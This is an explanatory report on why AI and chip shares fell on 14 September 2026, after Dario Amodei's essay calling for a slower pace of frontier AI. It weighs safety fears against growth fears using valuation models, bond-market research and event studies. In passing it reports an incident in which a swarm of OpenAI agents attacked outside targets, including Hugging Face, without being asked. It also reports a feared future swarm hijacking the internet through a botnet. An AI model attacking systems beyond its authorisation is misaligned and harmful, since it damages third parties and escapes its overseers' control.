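# Why AI shares fell in September 2026: safety fears or growth fears

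## The warnings and the fall in AI shares

On Monday 14 September 2026, shares in the companies that supply the AI industry fell in Asia, Europe and the United States, and chipmakers fell hardest. Two days earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. Two of his main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, agreed. Many investors and reporters attributed the fall to his call. Others suspected that the talk of danger was a cover for a business growing more slowly than its backers had hoped. People on both sides often confused the question of why prices fell with the question of why the leaders spoke. These are separate questions, because a warning can move prices whether or not it is sincere.

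In this report, a frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that build and run data centres at global scale, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out AI computing power, such as CoreWeave or Nebius. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and their chips.

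One company's capital spending on AI becomes revenue for its suppliers. When a lab wants more computing power, a hyperscaler or neocloud builds a data centre and fills it with processors from Nvidia or AMD and memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Those chipmakers buy machines from firms like ASML in the Netherlands, and Siemens Energy sells turbines to power the data centres. According to *刚刚，暴跌11%，超级巨头利空突袭，日韩股市大跌* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, OpenAI expected its spending on computing to reach about $750 billion by 2030, and Anthropic had signed computing agreements worth $517 billion in eleven months.

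Neither of those two labs had held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors who changed their minds about OpenAI over the weekend therefore could not sell its shares on Monday morning, but they could sell shares in its suppliers or in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that is one of its largest backers.

### The week before

The sequence began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon criticised the labs' safety work as inadequate for the pressure around it, not as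 fake. He also complained that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

His most quoted line, which Overton (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, put in the headline, was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Some reports got details wrong. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, called him Jason. The Chinese business news service 第一财经, in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), gave the date as the end of the century. That error matters in a story about markets because a danger seventy years away has almost no bearing on share prices today.

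Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Much of the message was public before markets closed for the weekend on Friday 11 September. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development. In the same week as Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, and on the Friday Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI might slow its most advanced work. The plan, with the chief executives' names on it, was new that weekend.

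### Amodei's essay

The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on Saturday 12 September. Its central sentence reads: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei gave two reasons why he had come round to this view over the preceding months.

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars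 of damage.

Amodei then proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support; Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, described a request for an antitrust waiver, so that competitors could coordinate on safety without breaking competition law.
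3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

An investor would find strikingly little about spending in this list. Only the first step was binding, and companies can let evaluators into the building without cancelling chip orders. The second would limit progress, but with no stated rate or start date. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress would still seem fast.

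That left plenty of room for interpretation. 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), from a Chinese financial website, separated three things that "slowing AI" might mean: releasing models less often, no longer expanding training runs so sharply, or cutting capex on data centres. The mildest of these would only delay some sales of AI products. The last would reduce orders and profits along the whole supply chain. Nobody had announced it. (Amodei returned to the subject that autumn: in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation.)

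### The replies

Altman agreed in a post on X the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, also agreed. Altman also hinted that the leading labs might be close to a pact on slowing down. 证券时报 noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a shared standards body before the essay came out.

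On the same Saturday, news came out that Altman had said in an interview recorded on Friday that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quoted him as saying that, with everything happening in safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment". Altman said he was happy to put off an IPO to do what safety required. The *New York Times* had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, but a leading consideration then was SpaceX's own IPO, after which SpaceX's shares jumped and then quickly tumbled.

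Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, wrote that the market had expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to list during the year. Anthropic kept preparing to list and had reportedly chosen the Nasdaq exchange. One estimate put its possible value at $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the man calling for restraint ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

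President Trump rejected the call before any major stock market had opened. Speaking to reporters on Sunday 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reported that on Monday Trump used Truth Social to mock Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without any regulatory framework. China's Foreign Ministry also criticised the calls as fear-mongering.

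Amodei's second step needed help from Washington and his third needed help from Beijing. Trump's first remarks came early enough that anyone who sold on Monday could already have known the White House was hostile, so sellers probably didn't have a slowdown imposed by the US government in mind. A voluntary slowdown was easier to imagine, although Amodei himself saw a problem with it. *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) reports that, in a CBS interview on Sunday, he said China might not join even if American companies slowed down.

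Suppliers and customers also commented on Monday. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but said the alarm set up a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He also agreed that the motives behind the calls were complicated. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed a deliberate pace for work on alignment.

### Monday 14 September

Tokyo and Seoul opened first. SoftBank fell as much as 13.2% soon after the opening. 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026) took that figure from Reuters, and many later accounts repeated it. It measures a fall during the session, whereas comparisons usually use the day's closing price. SoftBank closed down about 11%. Reports of a 10% fall mostly rounded the figure or came from earlier in the day.

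Some shares recovered during the day, while others fell further. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of memory chips, fell as much as 9.8% before recovering to a loss of 6.4%. SK Hynix's loss grew from 5.3% in the morning to 6.4%, and Samsung also ended lower than it began. The table gives closing figures where a source marks them as such. The figures for Asia and Siemens Energy come from 樊 (2026), *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*. Those for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index come from 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026), and those for the broad American indices come from China Daily's *US stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

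| Region | Share or index | Change on 14 September | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | SoftBank | −11% | 樊 |
| Asia | Kioxia | −6.4% | 樊 |
| Asia | SK Hynix (Seoul) | −6.4% | 樊 |
| Asia | Samsung Electronics | −4.1% | 樊 |
| Europe | ASML (US-listed share) | −7.25% | 第一财经 |
| Europe | Infineon | −7.72% | 第一财经 |
| Europe | Siemens Energy | more than −8% (possibly intraday) | 樊 |
| United States | Nvidia | −3.36% | 第一财经 |
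| United States | AMD | −4.4% | 第一财经 |
| United States | Micron | −5.25% | 第一财经 |
| United States | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% | 金融界 |
| United States | Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% | China Daily |
| United States | S&P 500 | −0.48% | China Daily |
| United States | Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.29% | China Daily |

Press reports give different figures for ASML and SK Hynix because their shares trade in more than one place. ASML fell about 6% in Europe and 7.25% in New York. The 7.6% fall reported for SK Hynix is for its American listing, not its shares in Seoul.

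SoftBank had the steepest fall in the table, but Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026) cited analysts who tied it to the news that OpenAI would not list this year. SoftBank holds a large stake in OpenAI, and without a listing it must wait longer for that stake to have a market price and be easy to sell. That would have been bad news even without Amodei's essay, so SoftBank's fall is the weakest evidence in the table of how investors reacted to the call for a slowdown.

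That day the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies with shares listed in the United States, had its largest fall since 1 July, and shares in all 30 companies fell. 樊 reported a preliminary count in which chip and AI hardware companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion in market value (share price times number of shares). The count has no published method, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

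The wider market moved much less. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies across industries, and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq each fell roughly half a percent. Technology shares within the S&P 500 fell 1.67%, but communication services rose 2.79% and health care 1.35%, and several hyperscalers also rose. In Tokyo, the Nikkei 225 fell 0.81%, while the broader Topix rose 0.74%, helped by bank shares. Investors were selling a particular group of companies, though rising oil prices and bond yields also gave them reasons to be nervous that day.

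Nvidia accounted for $176.6 billion of the reported $500 billion loss, about a third, although its 3.36% fall on 14 September was one of the smaller ones among chipmakers. Nvidia alone had gained $441.5 billion in a single session on 27 August, after forecasting revenue growth of around 70% for its 2028 financial year. Its shares were also falling before the essay. 第一财经 calculated that they lost 8.32% over the five sessions after 4 September, ending on the 14th, which means they had already fallen about 5% by Friday the 11th.

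That earlier slide shows that the essay cannot account for all of Nvidia's September losses. It does not show that investors were ignoring the warnings, because Coxon resigned on the first of those five days. AI shares had also been under pressure for some time from fears that their prices had climbed too high, according to Associated Press' *Asian shares trade mostly lower after AI stocks sink on Wall Street* (2026).

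According to the safety explanation, shares fell because investors treated the lab leaders' warnings as news of danger or of slower AI development. According to the growth explanation, slowing growth in AI revenue caused the warnings, the fall in shares, or both.

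## What each explanation claims and what it would do to a share price

An insincere warning can move share prices, and a sincere one may not if investors doubt that anyone will act on it. Evidence about the leaders' motives therefore cannot establish why shares fell, and the fall does not show whether the leaders were honest.

The safety explanation combines the catastrophe claim and the slowdown claim, and the growth explanation combines the weak-revenue claim and the cover claim. A reader can accept one claim in an explanation and reject the other.

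- The catastrophe claim: investors sold because the warnings made them think it likelier that AI would kill people or destroy businesses on a vast scale.
- The slowdown claim: investors sold because the warnings made them expect slower development of AI models, and so fewer orders for chips and data centres.
- The weak-revenue claim: investors sold because they took the warnings as a sign that the labs' revenue was growing more slowly than they had thought.
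- The cover claim: the leaders gave the warnings in order to hide or excuse slowing revenue growth, whatever investors made of them.

Only the cover claim is about the leaders' motives. It and the slowdown claim could both be true, if the leaders invented a reason and the market believed it. The cover claim could also be false while the weak-revenue claim is true, if investors suspected trouble that did not exist.

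An investor can draw a conclusion about revenue from a lab's call for a slowdown without catching anyone lying. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab's growth is weakening, and that a lab with weakening growth is twice as likely to make such a call as a healthy one. After the call, she should raise her estimate to 33%. If she thinks both kinds of lab are equally likely to make the call, she learns nothing about revenue from it and has no reason to sell on that ground.

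The cover claim is also narrower than the general complaint that the leaders were acting in their own interest. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American housing before 2008, wrote in a post reported by 樊 that the biggest companies were using risk warnings to hold down smaller competitors. A lab could have that motive while its revenue was booming, so evidence of the motive is not evidence that revenue was weak.

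The slowdown claim depends on a link between research and chip orders. Emmanuel Cau, head of European equity strategy at Barclays, told 第一财经 that investors were worried about whether capital spending would fall, or grow more slowly, for the sake of safer AI. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein thought the market was worrying too much. According to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), they argued that a slowdown is not a pause, that demand for AI chips now comes more from running models than from training them, and that chips were in short supply anyway. If that is right, a lab could stop training ever larger models and still need roughly as many chips to serve its customers, so an investor who expected a slowdown could still have reason to keep Nvidia shares.

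### A share price as discounted cash

A share is a claim on the cash a company will produce for its owners. Investors value it by estimating the cash for each future year and marking each amount down for the wait. The yearly rate of this markdown is the discount rate. At 10%, a payment of 110 due in a year is worth 100 today. In symbols, with C for the cash expected in year t and r for the discount rate:

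Value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

News can change a share's value by changing the expected cash or the discount rate. Each of the four claims can affect prices only by changing one of these.

A hypothetical chip supplier has just paid out cash of 10. That cash will grow 30% a year for five years, reaching 37.1, and 3% a year for ever after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the first five payments are worth about 85 today and all the later ones about 339, for a total of 424. Four fifths of the value comes from payments more than five years away, so an essay could in principle move the share price even if no customer cancelled an order.

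With one less year of fast growth, cash in the fifth year is 29.4 instead of 37.1, and every later payment is also a fifth lower because the slow growth starts from a smaller base. The supplier is then worth about 349, or 18% less. Investors are unlikely to have become certain of this over a weekend, but if they saw a one-in-three chance of losing the fast year, the price should fall by a third of 18%, or 6%, which is close to what the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost on 14 September.

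The fall in the supplier's value depends a good deal on whether the fast year is lost or only postponed. If growth is 3% in the first year and the five fast years then follow in full, the supplier is worth about 406, only 4% less than before. Even a certain one-year delay would therefore not produce a 6% fall. Amodei's proposal, under which progress would continue more slowly, looks at least as much like a delay as a loss. On these numbers, anyone who sold because of the slowdown must have feared something worse than a one-year delay, or must have had other reasons as well.

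| Change in the outlook for the invented supplier | Value today | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None: five fast years, 10% discount rate | 424 | – |
| The five fast years start one year later | 406 | −4% |
| Discount rate rises to 10.4% | 399 | −6% |
| Extra 0.5% chance of total loss every year | 390 | −8% |
| Four fast years instead of five | 349 | −18% |

A rise of 0.4 percentage points in the discount rate also produces a fall of 6%, even if nobody's view of AI changes, so the size of a fall does not reveal its cause. The figures also depend on the inputs, and a share priced for eight years of fast growth can fall further than one priced for five. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo, made a similar point about real prices, saying that AI valuations assumed continued rapid progress in models as well as strong demand.

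The weak-revenue claim changes the same part of the calculation as the slowdown claim. An investor who decides that customers are losing interest in AI also removes a year of fast growth from the chip supplier's forecast and gets the same value of 349, so the two claims imply the same effect on chipmakers' share prices.

The two explanations have different implications for the hyperscalers. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop adding data centres and "just digest what they have" (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell, as happened at Amazon when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic. Weak demand for AI would be worse for them, because they would own expensive data centres with too few paying users.

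### What fear of catastrophe would do

For a company whose cash grows at a steady rate g, the sum simplifies to C₁/(r − g). A firm that has just paid 10 and grows 3% a year is worth 10.3 divided by 0.07, or about 147. If the firm also has a 0.5% chance each year of being wiped out and never paying again, each future payment must be multiplied by 0.995 for every year before it. This has nearly the same effect as adding half a percentage point to the discount rate. The value drops to about 136, a fall of 7%.

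The same calculation also works in reverse. The S&P 500 fell about 0.5% on 14 September. If fear of catastrophe had caused the whole fall, investors' estimate of the yearly risk would have risen by only about 0.03 percentage points, or three in ten thousand.

Evan Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade comes to roughly 1% a year. If investors had gone from assuming no risk to accepting that figure, and had assumed no further danger after the tenth year, the steady firm would have lost about 8% of its value.

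A higher risk of catastrophe also poorly explains a fall concentrated in one industry. An extra 0.5% yearly risk would lower the fast-growing chip supplier's share price by 8% and the steady firm's by 7%, but chip shares fell about twelve times as far as the broad market.

But the small fall does not show that investors dismissed the danger. The calculation assumes that they mark shares down for outcomes in which nobody is left to spend the money, and they may not. An investor who becomes convinced that extinction is more likely than she had thought has little reason to move her money from shares into cash, bonds or gold, which would be just as useless to her if everyone died. A short position, a bet that pays off if a share price falls, would be no better, because she would have to be alive to collect. Selling helps her only if she then spends the money sooner than she had planned.

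*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026; first circulated in 2025) sets out the theory behind this. In the standard formula, today's price of a future payment is the expected value of the payment times a weight called the stochastic discount factor, which measures how much investors value an extra unit of money in each possible future. The weight is high in hard times, when money is scarce, and should be zero after extinction. A higher chance of extinction therefore lowers the price of every claim on the future but leaves the ratio between the prices of two payments due on the same date unchanged.

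In that theory, share prices fall because people respond to the danger by saving less. Real investors may not do this. A fund manager whose clients compare her with an index has little reason to plan for a disaster after which there would be no clients. If most investors behave like this, the risk they perceive could rise by far more than 0.03 points without affecting share prices.

This objection doesn't save the catastrophe claim, though. If investors do price in the risk of extinction, the broad market's small fall means their fear of it can have risen only slightly. If they don't, they didn't sell because of that fear.

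The claim is more plausible for disasters that people survive, such as Amodei's example of a botnet that causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, because there would still be investors afterwards and some companies would suffer more than others. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which found that shares fell further in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. But it is hard to see why a botnet should hurt chipmakers so much more than banks or airlines.

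A call to slow down could raise or lower how risky investors think AI is. Those who believed Amodei on Saturday learned that the head of a leading lab thought the danger was greater than they had supposed, but also that several labs might now do something about it.

### What interest rates might reveal

Economists who want to know what markets expect from AI often prefer government bonds to share prices. Chow and colleagues argue that share prices are a bad gauge because extinction would make all shares worthless, the company that builds the most powerful AI might not be listed, and a government might seize the profits. Faster growth can also lower share prices if it raises the discount rate by more than it adds to future cash flows.

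They look instead at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. Their starting point is an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they will not live to see it), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. People see less need to save if they expect to be much richer later, or to be dead, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and the explosive growth of 30% that some researchers expect from advanced AI gives 31%.

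This seems to offer the right test for 14 September. Real interest rates should have risen if investors came to fear extinction, and fallen if they came to expect slower AI progress and therefore slower economic growth.

The evidence for the rule is much stronger for growth than for extinction. Using forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, although growth accounted for only a small part of the movement in rates. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that they had found essentially no evidence on interest rates and existential risk. They relied instead on studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

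Andrews and Farboodi then looked at how bonds had actually responded to AI news. They tracked the yields on American government bonds for thirty trading days before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

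The paper separated good news about progress from bad using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 cases where progress had apparently beaten expectations, and it was statistically significant only there.

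The simple rule predicts the opposite if AI progress means faster growth or more danger. Taken at face value, the paper's model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. The paper describes these magnitudes as large and the model's assumptions as restrictive. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome also cannot fully explain the price moves. The formula implies that such a change would not affect the price ratio between ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date, but that ratio moved.

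Other economists have explained how yields could fall even as growth speeds up. Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that, in such models, AI may enrich people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds save more because they expect to become poorer. The type of AI model released also seems to matter. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields moved in one direction after releases of closed models and in the other after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

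So the bond market's move on 14 September does not show whether the catastrophe claim or the slowdown claim is right, since economists disagree about which way yields should go when AI speeds up. A smaller result from Andrews and Farboodi is more relevant to the fall in chip shares. They found that the share price of Nvidia, the main company selling the chips, showed no lasting departure from its usual path, on average, around the same 30 releases. But those releases were news about what models can do. A warning about how fast labs will develop their models is a different sort of news and could have a stronger effect.

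### Event studies and a crowded Monday

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that if investors are rational, prices reflect the effects of an event at once, so an economist can measure those effects from the prices around it. She chooses the period in which the news arrived, then uses earlier data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. From this she estimates how the share would have moved over the chosen period without the news. The difference between the actual and the expected move is the abnormal return, and she checks whether it is large compared with the share's ordinary ups and downs.

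Suppose the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index normally moves 2% when the S&P 500 moves 1%. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% on 14 September, so the chip index should have fallen about 1%. It fell 5.86%, which leaves an abnormal return of about −4.9%.

That figure reflects everything chip investors learned between Friday's close and Monday's, beyond what moved the whole market. They learned of Amodei's essay, but also that OpenAI would not list in 2026 and that Trump opposed a slowdown. Roytburg reported that on Monday oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year American government bonds touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Subtracting the market's move removes the effect of oil and interest rates only if chip shares responded to them in their usual proportion to the market. Shares whose value depends on profits far in the future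 can respond more strongly when rates rise, as the table's discount-rate row suggests.

The S&P 500 is also a problematic benchmark because Nvidia and other AI companies make up a large part of it, so it fell partly because of the news whose effect the economist is trying to isolate. Coxon had resigned on the Tuesday, so a window that opens on Friday evening also leaves out anything investors had already concluded from the resignation.

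One common precaution is to drop companies that had other major news at the same time. *Confounders in Event Studies* gives McWilliams and Siegel's rule, which excludes firms that had another major event within a two-day window around the one under study. Excluding SoftBank because of its stake in OpenAI would be in the spirit of that rule. The rule does not help with oil or interest rates, which affected every company at once.

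Another remedy is to study many dates. Andrews and Farboodi pooled 30 releases because the change in a price between two dates "reflects all information that arrives between those dates, not just information about AI". Other news should raise prices around some releases and lower them around others, so its effects should largely cancel out, but this method can't be applied to a single Monday.

Large market moves often lack any clear cause, and even a careful study of a single day would have to allow for that. In the classic work on this, *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) traced about a fifth of the monthly variation in American share prices between 1926 and 1985 to surprises in factors such as dividends, industrial production, inflation and interest rates. Even with a looser method, they found it difficult to explain more than a third.

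They then picked 49 political, military and policy events that had led the front page of the *New York Times* and that its business section had described as affecting the market. Some caused large moves: the market fell 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, and 4.37% on the Monday after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But responses were small on the whole, and many of the largest market moves came on days with no major news. CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* describes a later researcher's conclusion that the mystery had, if anything, deepened, because the unexplained moves had grown.

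Given those findings, the fact that the essay came just before the fall doesn't show that it caused it. But the findings apply less strongly here than they would to a crash of the whole market, because Cutler and his co-authors studied broad indices. A fall concentrated in one industry, on the first trading day after news about that industry, is less puzzling.

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1936 that investors price shares by what they think other people think, which makes the explanations' claims about investors harder to separate. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cites this view in a summary of research on newspaper accounts of large market jumps. Someone who sold Nvidia that Monday may have had no opinion about extinction, model training or Anthropic's revenue, and may have sold only because they read the headlines and expected everyone else to sell.

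## The case that the warnings moved the market

The safety explanation, in the form most of its supporters gave it, is an argument in four steps:

1. On the first trading day after the call for a slowdown, chip shares fell much further than they usually do.
2. Nothing else that became public that weekend would have hurt chip shares so much more than other shares.
3. The call gave investors a reason to expect fewer orders for chips.
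4. Investors and analysts said that this was what worried them.

Monday's closing prices establish step 1. Step 2 is the hardest to defend, because investors learned a lot between Friday evening and Monday morning.

### From Saturday's essay to Monday's close

A closed stock exchange can't show when investors changed their minds. Amodei published on Saturday, Trump replied on Sunday and oil rose as trading resumed, so a share that opened lower on Monday reflected all three events. Prices on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that never closes, may show when investors reacted.

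Traders on Hyperliquid buy and sell perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that track the price of something else, such as a share in SK Hynix. While the share is trading, regular payments between the two sides keep the contract close to its price. At the weekend the contract starts from Friday's closing price and moves only with orders on Hyperliquid, then returns to the share price when the stock exchange reopens. Someone who expects a share that closed at 100 to open at 95 can sell the contract at 98 on Saturday and gain 3 if that happens. The weekend price is therefore a forecast of Monday's opening price. A contract that fell on Saturday afternoon would have fallen before Trump spoke and before oil trading resumed.

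These forecasts have a decent record overall. Devens's *Price Discovery in Hyperliquid's Weekend Markets*, which was funded by a lobby group for Hyperliquid, compared 614 weekend prices with the openings that followed. When a contract had moved more than 1%, it had the direction right 94.9% of the time. But for shares listed outside the United States, the typical error was larger than it would have been if one had assumed no change since Friday.

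The research firm Four Pillars found the same unevenness in Korea, where the contracts matched the direction of Samsung's Monday move on 15 of 16 weekends but SK Hynix's on only 10. On one June weekend the SK Hynix contract rose 0.11%, and the share then opened 10.34% lower. Alliumresearch's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* reports that in July the price Hyperliquid uses to decide whether SK Hynix traders can keep their positions dropped 18.4% in two minutes. Traders also couldn't bet on the labs themselves there in September, because the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts had ended in mid-June, according to the data company Dune.

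So a weekend fall in the Samsung contract would be useful evidence, but a fall in the SK Hynix contract would be weak evidence. Without the contracts' prices for 12 and 13 September, the argument from timing has to begin with the Asian stock exchanges. The table tracks the fall from there in New York time. Two TheStreet Pro articles supply the figures: *Equity Slide Resumes, Pressured by AI Concerns and Oil Prices* for those before the US open, and *US Equity Markets Bend But Don’t Break* for the afternoon and the close.

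| New York time | Market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, from 8 pm | Tokyo and Seoul open; SoftBank soon falls as much as 13.2% | 凤凰网 |
| Monday, from 3 am | Europe opens; by the end of its session the chip equipment makers ASM International and BE Semiconductor are down 10% and 8.2% | 樊 |
| Monday, 9 am | Before New York opens, the Nasdaq-100 is down 1.8%, AMD over 5% and Marvell over 7.4% | TheStreet Pro |
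| Monday, 11:26 am | The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index is down almost 6% | Roytburg |
| Monday, early afternoon | The broad American indices are back to about where they closed on Friday | TheStreet Pro |
| Monday, 4 pm | The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closes down 5.9%, the S&P 500 down 0.5% | TheStreet Pro |

By the time New York opened, American investors had seen shares fall in Tokyo, Seoul and Amsterdam, and some were probably reacting to that, so the falls in the three regions are not three separate pieces of evidence.

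The Asian opening is the most informative part of the table. Tokyo and Seoul close on Friday before New York opens, so on Monday morning their investors were also responding to Friday's American session. Now Finance's *【FINTERVIEW】揀美AI股呢兩類秤先(下)* reported that American shares, including technology shares, rose in that session even though core inflation came in slightly above forecasts. Asian investors sold AI shares anyway, which suggests that they were reacting to something from the weekend.

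### What else investors learned that weekend

Several events could have moved the market. Saudi Arabia kept its main east-west oil pipeline shut after Friday's drone strikes, Iran and other Gulf powers postponed a meeting, and attackers struck again near the region's two most important oil routes. Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, rose as much as 3.9%.

Monday's trading is evidence against oil as the main cause of the fall in chip shares. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, credited a midday easing in oil prices with limiting the market's losses, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. If oil had been holding chip shares down, they should have recovered too, but the chip index closed about where it had stood before noon. Interest rates remain a possible cause, because yields on American government bonds closed at their highest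 levels in years.

Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list in 2026 is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out, because it concerned the same industry. A listing would have brought OpenAI cash to spend on computing, so a delay could hurt its suppliers as well as SoftBank. Gavin and Nguyen reported in *AI's most explosive hardware trades are hitting a wall* that talk of a delay was contributing to weakness in AI shares on a day in June when Lumentum and Coherent, which make optical parts for data centres, fell about 5%. Investors half expected the delay by September, so its confirmation should have had a smaller effect. Altman also gave safety as the reason for the delay, so an investor who believed him and sold because of it was still reacting to the safety concerns, though by a different route from the one in step 3.

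Chip shares fell despite weekend news that should have helped AI shares. Trump's hostility made an American law imposing a slowdown less likely, and the Chinese lab Z.AI raised another $5 billion, some of which it would presumably spend on computing.

### What investors said they feared

Takayuki Miyajima, a senior economist at Sony Financial Group, said the weekend's calls for a slowdown might put selling pressure on AI and chip shares in Tokyo. 凤凰网 reported the remark as a forecast, which makes it better evidence than an explanation offered after prices have fallen. But the remark predicts only the likely selling and doesn't give the reasoning behind it.

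Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, told 樊 that if the calls led to slower capital spending on AI, there would be far-reaching consequences for the economy and important parts of the stock market, because that spending had driven the rally. Charu Chanana of Saxo, who had pointed out that AI valuations assumed rapid progress in models, added that with expectations so high, "even a possible delay can trigger profit-taking".

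Money managers gave similar accounts in Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth said that investors were punishing chipmakers because they were the companies most exposed to slower improvement in AI. James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management said that share prices left "virtually zero margin of error for an industry-imposed speed limit". Kratz was more worried about governments overreacting with regulation than about development actually slowing.

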